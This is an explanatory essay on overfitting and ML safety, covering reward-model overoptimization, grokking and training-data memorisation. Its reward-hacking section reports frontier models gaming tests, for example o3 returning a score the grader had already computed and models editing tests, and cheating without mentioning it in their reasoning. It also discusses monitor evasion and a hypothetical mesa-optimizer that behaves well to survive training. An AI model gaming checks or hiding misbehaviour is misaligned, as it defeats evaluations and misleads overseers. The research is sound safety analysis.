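Repeated sampling can show whether trying again would help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Developers can therefore combine several attempts to reduce erratic errors but not consistent ones. Averaging works for answering questions, but often not for an agent that deletes files or sends money, because nobody can undo the first attempt.

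Sampling also shows how far to trust a single test. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90 percent of the time, while 30 independent attempts will all miss it only about 4 percent of the time. If the dangerous answer comes up once in 1,000 attempts, 30 attempts will still miss it 97 percent of the time. The absolute rate of dangerous answers therefore matters more than error-incoherence when judging how far to trust a test.

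Sampling can identify questions on which a model keeps making the same mistake. Safety researchers can look for the cause by changing the conditions. If supplying a missing fact corrects the answer, the model probably lacked knowledge. If the model solves equally difficult problems but fails whenever success would lead to its own replacement, lack of skill is a poor explanation. For long tasks, one reader of the paper proposed repeating the relevant safety instruction just before the step where the agent went wrong. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of the instruction.

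## Is gaming a reward a kind of overfitting?

Reward hacking resembles overfitting when the reward comes from a model that has learned people's preferences from too few examples. Collecting more examples and stopping training earlier then help, as they do against overfitting. Reward hacking is less like overfitting when the reward measures the wrong thing, because more data of the same kind can't correct that, and a model that has learned to cheat may also score well on new tests. Much of the cheating that evaluators found in leading models in 2025 and 2026 exploited flawed or exposed tests, and overfitting is a poor description of it.

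### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2022 essay *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* presents overfitting as an example. Someone who wants a network to classify new images has to train it on a separate set of images as a proxy. Gradient descent can't directly improve accuracy, so they also use the training loss as a proxy for accuracy.

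At first, accuracy on new images improves as the loss falls. Then it stops improving, and with further training it often gets worse while the loss keeps falling. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law. He sees the same pattern in schools that teach to a standardized test, and in science when researchers earn a bonus for each publication.

He hopes that remedies for overfitting will transfer to such cases:

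- Early stopping, which he considers the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting.
- Regularization, which penalises unusual solutions.
- Random noise in the inputs, the parameters or the network's internal state.
- Training data that better match the conditions of use.
- A model much smaller or much larger than the size that just fits the data.

Sohl-Dickstein warns against applying the advice about larger models to institutions, because making an institution better at pursuing the wrong goal is "a terrible idea". He notes that the strong version of Goodhart's law is "not simply overfitting". By his definition, a model overfits when its proxy score exceeds its real score, even if the real score never declines.

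### How hard can developers push a reward model?

In post-training, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this second step goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

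The experiments used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights.

To measure how far each method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's answers, in units called nats. Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the divergence and fitted these curves to the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

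best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n formula, chosen using up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, then R = d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero at d = 2, so R peaks at a divergence of d² = 4 nats. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 4 nats at about 148 samples.

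| Samples n | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward would fall back to its starting value at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. With the same constants, the curve for reinforcement learning would peak at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats. The fitted constants differ between methods, but reinforcement learning did need far more divergence both to improve the model and to make it worse, so a safe divergence limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

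Several of the results fit the overfitting picture. Training the reward model on more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less decline. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons was much better. Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. A penalty on divergence worked like early stopping, since it ended the optimization sooner without improving the gold reward at any given divergence.

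Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the type of curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

### Why the gold reward falls

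Random errors in the reward model can't by themselves explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, then on average half of any gain in score is real, so the average true reward still rises with the score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops being useful. The optimization itself causes this distribution shift. Training an image network doesn't change the new images it will have to classify, even when it overfits, but post-training a language model keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to judge.

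Developers can respond by collecting ratings of the new answers and retraining the reward model. If a and b stay constant and distances add up across rounds, splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final reward. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their curve but did not test it.

### A small sample or a wrong objective

Let V be the real value of an answer, L the average rating that people would give it, and U the reward model's score. The total error has two parts:

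U − V = (U − L) + (L − V)

The first part, U − L, comes from learning from a finite sample. It shrinks as developers collect more ratings, as long as the ratings cover the relevant kinds of answer and the reward model is large enough to learn from them. The second part, L − V, is the raters' own error, and collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't change it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how quickly more data helps and proved that, in a simplified setting, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

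If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent. The formula also implies that, when developers use early stopping, the divergence they allow should grow with log M. A lower limit gives up some of the possible gain, and a higher one risks over-optimization.

In both studies, a gold model supplied the labels and also defined the true reward, so L − V was zero by design. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

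More data can even make the result worse. Suppose ratings average 5 for a correct answer and 6 for a wrong but confident one, with a standard deviation of 4 for each. The wrong answer gets the higher average score about 64 percent of the time with four ratings per answer, and more than 99.9 percent of the time with 400.

Held-out ratings wouldn't reveal this mistake because they come from the same raters, so a reward model that scores the confident answer higher would predict them well. Early stopping has the same weakness, since developers can only stop at the right moment if they have a measure that tracks the real goal.

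### When a divergence penalty fails

Developers commonly penalise a language model for diverging from its starting point, much as weight decay penalises large parameters. The penalty protects against bad solutions only if they are far from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that some bad solutions can be arbitrarily close to it.

The reward is modeled as the true value plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error has a light tail, the probability that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows, while with a heavy tail that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

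Suppose the starting model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², so its rewards have a heavy tail. The chance of a reward above a million is then one in a trillion. If a new model produces answers with rewards that high once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, but it diverges from the starting model by only about 0.00015 nats. If the starting model's probability of a reward above t instead falls as e^(−t), a new model must diverge by at least about 7.6 nats to raise the average reward by 10.

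When the extreme rewards come from errors, the extra 10 points don't benefit users. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the starting model while being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty increases the true value without limit, as long as the true value has no upper bound.

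They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for answers with extreme scores found little to exploit. Giving the highest-scoring answer in 1 percent of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

The theorem shows that useless, high-scoring models exist close to the starting model, but training might not find them. The reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of the true value, which is probably not the case for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents this kind of failure. A pass-or-fail software test has such a limit, but a model can still game it because a faked pass gets the same reward as a real one.

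### How often leading models cheat

Many recent measurements concern programming tasks, where cheating is easier to identify than in conversation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks. On another set, it cheated more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the rate may have been higher on the second set because the model could see the whole scoring program. In one run, the scoring program had already calculated the correct answer, and o3 found it and returned it as its own work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time.

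*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing special code for their exact inputs. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered software-repair tasks but only 2.9 percent of the altered short programming problems.

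*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as about 14 percent.

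These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks offered different opportunities to cheat and the researchers counted cheating differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them for this reason and treats a comparison within one model family as more informative. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9 percent of the time. This suggests that the extra training encouraged cheating, though it is only one pair of models.

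Greater capability has no consistent effect on how often models cheat. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that training methods strongly shape the rate of cheating. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Developers therefore can't expect larger models to solve this problem, although larger models sometimes do solve overfitting. Task difficulty may matter more than capability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games, and most cheated more as the games got harder.

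### Cheating that generalizes

A model that has learned to look for weaknesses in a scoring program can, unlike an overfitted model, also score well on new tasks, because the programs that score those tasks have weaknesses too. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in the evaluation. Its cheating was probably a habit that had been rewarded in training and carried over.

A later evaluation shows how much cheating can distort a test. METR (2026) estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number reliable. Cheating could greatly raise the model's score on unfamiliar tasks, which overfitting would have lowered.

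### Which remedies worked

Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies on their impossible tasks. Their strictest instructions to the model were to stop and explain if a test was wrong. In another experiment, the model could end the task by flagging it for a person.

| Remedy | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
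| Strict instructions | o3 | Short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5 | Software repair | 66% | 54% |
| Option to flag the task | GPT-5 | Software repair | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | o3 | Software repair | 49% | 12% |

The option to flag a task helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions are also unreliable across settings. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat lowered its cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5 to 20 percent.

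Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, though the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The overfitting analogy is useful here because hiding a test works like holding out data: a model can't write special code for inputs it has never seen. But hiding the evaluation wouldn't help if it had a predictable flaw, such as a judge who always prefers longer answers. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance and stopped models from editing them, but it didn't stop other kinds of cheating.

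Developers can also improve the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training a small model to write stories using scores from an AI judge. Ordinary training against the judge raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6, and some models trained on their own judgements put stray symbols into their stories. A method that compared answers in pairs and changed the grading criteria over time reduced repetition to 7.5.

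Penalising every cheat a monitor detects is riskier. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on software repair. A model trained against such a monitor could learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating the monitor catches. Similarly, when developers tune a model on their validation data, those data no longer provide an independent check. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing those instead of punishing the model.

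Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace monitoring it. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

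## Does grokking show that abilities can appear suddenly?

Grokking shows that a network can get much better at handling new data long after it has fitted its training data. In the clearest cases, the network is small and is trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Researchers who looked inside one such network found that the new ability had formed gradually. Grokking is therefore good evidence that a network can change while its measured performance stays flat, but weak evidence that a large language model will suddenly gain many new abilities at once.

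### A very late improvement

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. One network learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock, so 96 + 2 = 1. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 5 comes after 4, and trained on half of the possible equations.

The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any ability to answer the held-back equations until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The loss on the held-back equations began to rise after about 100 steps, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the network generalized.

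The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table. In that range, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 percent, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training equations and accuracy on the held-back ones rose at closer to the same time.

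Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the parody about overfitting, pointed out that the graph of the division run makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. Its time axis is logarithmic, so the 900,000 steps between 100,000 and a million take up the same space as the 900 steps between 100 and 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the improvement would fill most of the graph. Pope added that grokking can be fast, usually when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which this run lacked.

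### Gradual progress beneath the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. Their single-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. It trained with weight decay on 30 percent of the 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs.

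The network had learned to add numbers by rotating around a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

- Turn a and b into the angles wa and wb, and represent each angle by its sine and cosine.
- Combine them with the standard identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

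For example, 100 + 30 = 130, which is 113 more than 17. Adding 113 only adds whole turns around the circle, so 17 gets the highest score.

The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent.

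Once they knew the algorithm, they could track it during training. One of their measures was the loss on the training data after removing the five frequencies from the output. Removing them barely affects a network that only memorises, so this loss rises as the network relies more on the algorithm.

| Epochs | Visible performance | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises the training pairs |
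| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | The algorithm forms and gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised answers |

The algorithm was therefore in place before the jump. But the researchers could build their measures only because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when a jump will happen. The sum of the squared weights also fell during the flat period. Anyone could have recorded that without knowing the algorithm, but they could not have inferred from it what the network was about to learn.

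### Why the network switches

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the switch by a difference in efficiency between circuits, the mechanisms inside the network that compute answers. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. An efficient circuit produces high confidence with small weights.

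The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. The general circuit forms later. If it is more efficient, the network can keep the same confidence at a lower penalty by relying on it more. Gradient descent therefore keeps strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even after accuracy on the training data is perfect. Accuracy on new data rises when the general circuit's answers start to outweigh the memorised ones.

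The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer to it. Suppose the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weights and the memorising circuit needs 0.05 units per example. They need the same amount at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. With 4,000 examples, the general circuit needs half as much as the memorising one. With 1,000, it needs twice as much, so weight decay favours the memorising circuit.

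This account predicts that a network can lose an ability it already has. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the addition pairs, then continued training it on a small subset of them. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs dropped to almost zero, even though the network had received no new or conflicting information. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the account also predicts. Near the critical size, a few of the 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy, 83 percent in one case.

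These successful predictions make the explanation more convincing than one devised only to fit known results. It is incomplete, because the division run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a weaker built-in preference that does the same job more slowly. (Hubinger took this kind of preference as evidence of low path dependence.)

The account by Varma and colleagues also implies that sharp jumps are a special case. Modular addition has an efficient kind of solution that forms slowly and an inefficient kind that forms quickly, with nothing in between. Predicting text takes many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect these to vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they form.

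### A race between memorising and generalizing

Grokking also depends on the size of the model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat it as a race between memorizing and generalizing. For small transformers of many sizes, they measured how many epochs a model needs to memorize random labels and how many it needs to generalize on modular division, with the same amount of information in both training sets. Small models generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set, because memorizing would have taken them longer. Larger models memorized faster, and grokking first appeared at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing.

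Song and Ye found that memorising time depends mainly on f, the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1·f)

They estimated capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the division table modulo 113 holds about 43,300 bits. To memorise it, a model with 110,000 parameters would use half its capacity (f = 0.5) and need about 3,100 epochs, while a model with 550,000 parameters would use a tenth and need only 37 epochs.

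More data slows memorising down. Song and Ye predicted that for primes above about 168, no model size would produce grokking in every run. When they tested 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs at every model size showed no delay. Language models usually train on far more text than they could memorise, so grokking should be rare in them. This extrapolates a long way from arithmetic tables, but Power and colleagues also found that more data shortened the delay. If developers run short of text and repeat it many times, training will become more like the grokking experiments.

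Grokking depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made networks grok on images, language and molecules, and eliminated grokking on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. Pope concluded that grokking is probably a side effect of moderately bad training setups. He thinks networks generalize from the start in a good setup, which the developers of a very advanced AI would presumably have. His objection is reasonable for abilities that developers measure and tune for, but weaker for abilities that nobody tests, since nobody would notice that those were arriving late.

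### Delayed gains in a language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on most of its text about once. They used ten copies of the model saved at regular intervals during pretraining. They classed a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed about the same until the end of pretraining. This is a loose use of the word because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model can predict a passage well without having been trained on it.

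They found no moment when the model, having already fitted most of its data, improved on everything. Different passages settled at different times, and benchmark scores improved steadily only after enough passages had settled. More passages had to settle before this happened for mathematics and programming than for common sense or specialised knowledge.

Li and colleagues then grouped passages by when their loss settled and test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In the mathematics groups they present, correct answers came well after the training loss on the matching passages had gone flat, so the gains could not be seen coming from the loss. The delay was longer for passages that settled later.

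The delays are interesting, but the sharp jumps in these results come partly from the method. If researchers group questions by the moment the model starts getting them right, each group will show a jump at that moment, even if overall accuracy rises smoothly. Li and colleagues also measured the flat loss on passages they had selected because the loss on them had settled. With only ten saved copies of the model, the timing is approximate.

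They also found a possible warning sign. OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a set of passages had settled, the routes that different passages took through the experts became more alike. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark results and can be measured using only training data. Unlike the measures for modular addition, it doesn't require knowing the finished algorithm first. However, most of the evidence comes from one model.

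### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known dispute about sudden abilities concerns model size, not training length. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models did poorly on many benchmarks until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly, while their loss fell smoothly. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

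Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the model scores q¹⁰. As q rises steadily from 50 to 80, 90 and 99 percent, the score goes from 0.1 to 11, 35 and 90 percent. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to someone who tracked only the score, though they could have anticipated it by tracking q.

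This explains how a jump can arise without any abrupt change in the model, but the jump can still matter. A program that is 90 percent correct may be useless, and an attacker whose plan needs ten successful steps gains little until nearly all of them work.

Grokking is not an artefact of this kind, because the test loss also drops suddenly, and loss reflects partial improvement. The smooth quantities that Nanda and colleagues found describe the mechanism inside the network. Every sudden ability may have a smooth measure behind it, but that measure is useful for forecasting only if someone finds it before the ability appears.

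### When the loss itself changes course

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026, although until recently a common reassurance was that pretraining loss, at least, falls predictably. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its record of the loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which measures how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predict a held-back sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

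This striking change isn't grokking, which happens within one training run, after the network has fitted its training data. OpenAI's record compares different models, which its researchers built with different methods and amounts of computing power. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is an artefact of measurement, but notes that the held-back sample is small.

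The years before the bend are at least as relevant to forecasting. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. The flat loss curve hid large changes here because it left out reinforcement learning.

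Capability measures don't follow the loss closely in the other direction either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics in April and attributed it to reasoning models. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break to match the recent one in the loss. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Even someone who could forecast the loss perfectly would not know which abilities come with it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted those abilities for the models on OpenAI's graph.

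### From grokking to dangerous optimizers

The essay *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* uses grokking to argue that a dangerous optimizer could emerge suddenly inside a model. Suppose that reinforcement learning has trained an agent until it has memorised an excellent but very complicated set of responses. A circuit that plans ahead might be much simpler than the memorised responses. At first it would match them only in a few situations, but training that favours simplicity would let it take over there as long as:

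complexity of the memorised responses > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying when to use it

A better planner would match the responses in more situations and so gain more control. Training would select it only for matching the existing behaviour, so its goals in other situations could be anything. If it were much more capable than the circuits it replaced, it might work out how training selects circuits and behave well to survive.

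The first half of this argument has some experimental support. In models trained on modular addition, a simpler mechanism replaced a memorised one while performance on the training data stayed the same. This is the most worrying feature of grokking for safety, because developers can't conclude that a model's mechanism is unchanged from the fact that its behaviour in training is unchanged.

The second half goes well beyond the evidence. The addition circuit had no goals, and it replaced the memorised answers only because it produced the same answers more efficiently. Any reasoning about its own survival would make a planner more complex, so the same pressure would work against that reasoning unless it improved performance. The essay supports the idea of a sudden gain in capability with an analogy to human cultural evolution, not with results from networks. One reader objected that the setups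 in which researchers observe grokking differ materially from language model training, but still thought grokking hinted at a general pattern, that simple solutions often exist but help only once many parts of a network work together.

The essay also draws on a conjecture from Nanda and a colleague that large models grok many small things at different times, so that the jumps blend into a smooth curve. If that is right, individual skills could arrive abruptly while overall performance improves steadily. That would be a reason to test dangerous skills individually and often, since an average score could hide a sudden gain in any one of them. But it would not justify expecting a leap across all skills at once, as in the "sharp left turn" that some safety researchers fear. The network that learned addition modulo 113 became good only at the task it was training on.

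Another of Pope's objections matters more for questions about goals. Most grokking experiments compare a network that has memorised its data with one that has found the general rule, and there is only one right way to fill in the rest of an addition table. Safety researchers mostly want to know which of several general rules a model will learn when all of them fit the training data. Pope was more interested in grokking experiments on sentence structure, where a network can generalise in more than one way.

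## Does a model that does not overfit also not memorise?

No, a large language model can predict new text about as well as its training text and still have memorised passages of that training text word for word. Overfitting is measured with averages, and an average over trillions of tokens hardly changes when a model stores a few million short passages exactly. The classical intuition has therefore led people to underestimate privacy risks and the risks from harmful documents in training data. It also encourages the opposite mistake of dismissing a model's abilities as "just memorised", when a model can both memorise and generalise.

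### Leaks and the gap between training and test error

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, studied leaks with a guessing game called membership inference. A coin toss decides whether an attacker receives an example from the model's training set or a fresh example from the same source. The attacker can query the model and then has to guess which kind of example it is. The attacker's success is:

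advantage = share of training examples recognised − share of fresh examples mistaken for training examples

An attacker could guess "training example" whenever the model gives the right answer. The attacker's advantage would then equal training accuracy minus test accuracy. It would be 0.14 against Zhang and Bengio's Inception network, which had 100 percent training accuracy and 86 percent test accuracy. It would be zero against a model with no such gap, but a cleverer attacker might still be able to tell that model's training examples from other examples.

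Yeom and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean a large gap between training and test loss. They proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for a model to leak information about its training data. In their counterexample, someone secretly replaces the training algorithm with a malicious version. The resulting model predicts new data almost as well as a normally trained one, but it reveals exactly which examples it was trained on. Because this counterexample involves sabotage, it left open whether ordinary training could also cause leaks without overfitting.

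### Exact copies from a model that hardly overfits

Many people assumed that a model could not memorise its training data without overfitting. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, trace this assumption to the small gap between training and test loss in language models. They quote a comment from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that copying from any given work was likely to be "de minimis", or too small to matter.

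"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" tests for memorisation in GPT-2, whose training loss was only about 10 percent lower than its test loss. The researchers generated a large amount of text, selected 1,800 samples that the model seemed likely to have memorised, and found that 604 were exact copies of training text. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details such as addresses and phone numbers. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document, though sometimes many times within it, as when every reply in an email thread quoted the same link. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 had memorised more than 18 times as much as the 124-million-parameter version.

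Average loss can't reveal copying on this scale. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats per token on new text, and has memorised one token in 100,000 of its training data so well that the loss there is zero. Its average training loss is then only 0.00003 nats lower than its loss on new text. A gap that small wouldn't count as overfitting, but in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the memorised text amounts to 150 million tokens, or about 1,500 long books.

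In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorisation during training in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which predictions on held-out text got worse. Before that point, larger models had generally memorised more of the training text than smaller ones. However, the researchers counted a token as memorised whenever the model's top prediction for it was correct, and a better model would also predict more tokens correctly in text it had never seen. The models also learned nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives, which is more specific evidence of memorisation because general knowledge of English rarely determines a particular name or date.

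### Why good predictions can require memorising

The classical picture treats memorising as a failure to find the pattern. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many real datasets the best possible predictions require it. He measures how far a training method memorises the label of an example as follows:

memorization = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

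If a network recognises a photograph of a rare bird only when that photograph is in its training set, the photograph's memorisation value is close to 1. The average of this value over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network that memorises many labels will therefore show a gap, but the gap need not be a sign of harm.

Feldman's argument starts from the "long tail" of natural data, in which a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. Suppose a training set of n images contains only one image of some kind. That kind may make up about one in n of all images, in which case memorising the label will probably help with later images of that kind. Or the image may be an outlier that never recurs, in which case memorising its label doesn't help. The learner can't tell which from a single example, so the best policy is to memorise the label in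 either case.

His numerical example has 50,000 kinds of example, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A method that doesn't fit them has an error about seven percentage points above the best possible error. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15 percent. Even a doubtful label is worth memorising if it is more likely to be right than any other label. But when the training set contains many similar examples, the others show what the right label is, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

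Feldman points to private training methods, which prevent a model from memorising individual labels by limiting the influence of any single example. In one comparison, these methods lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. They also hamper training in other ways, so the lost memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

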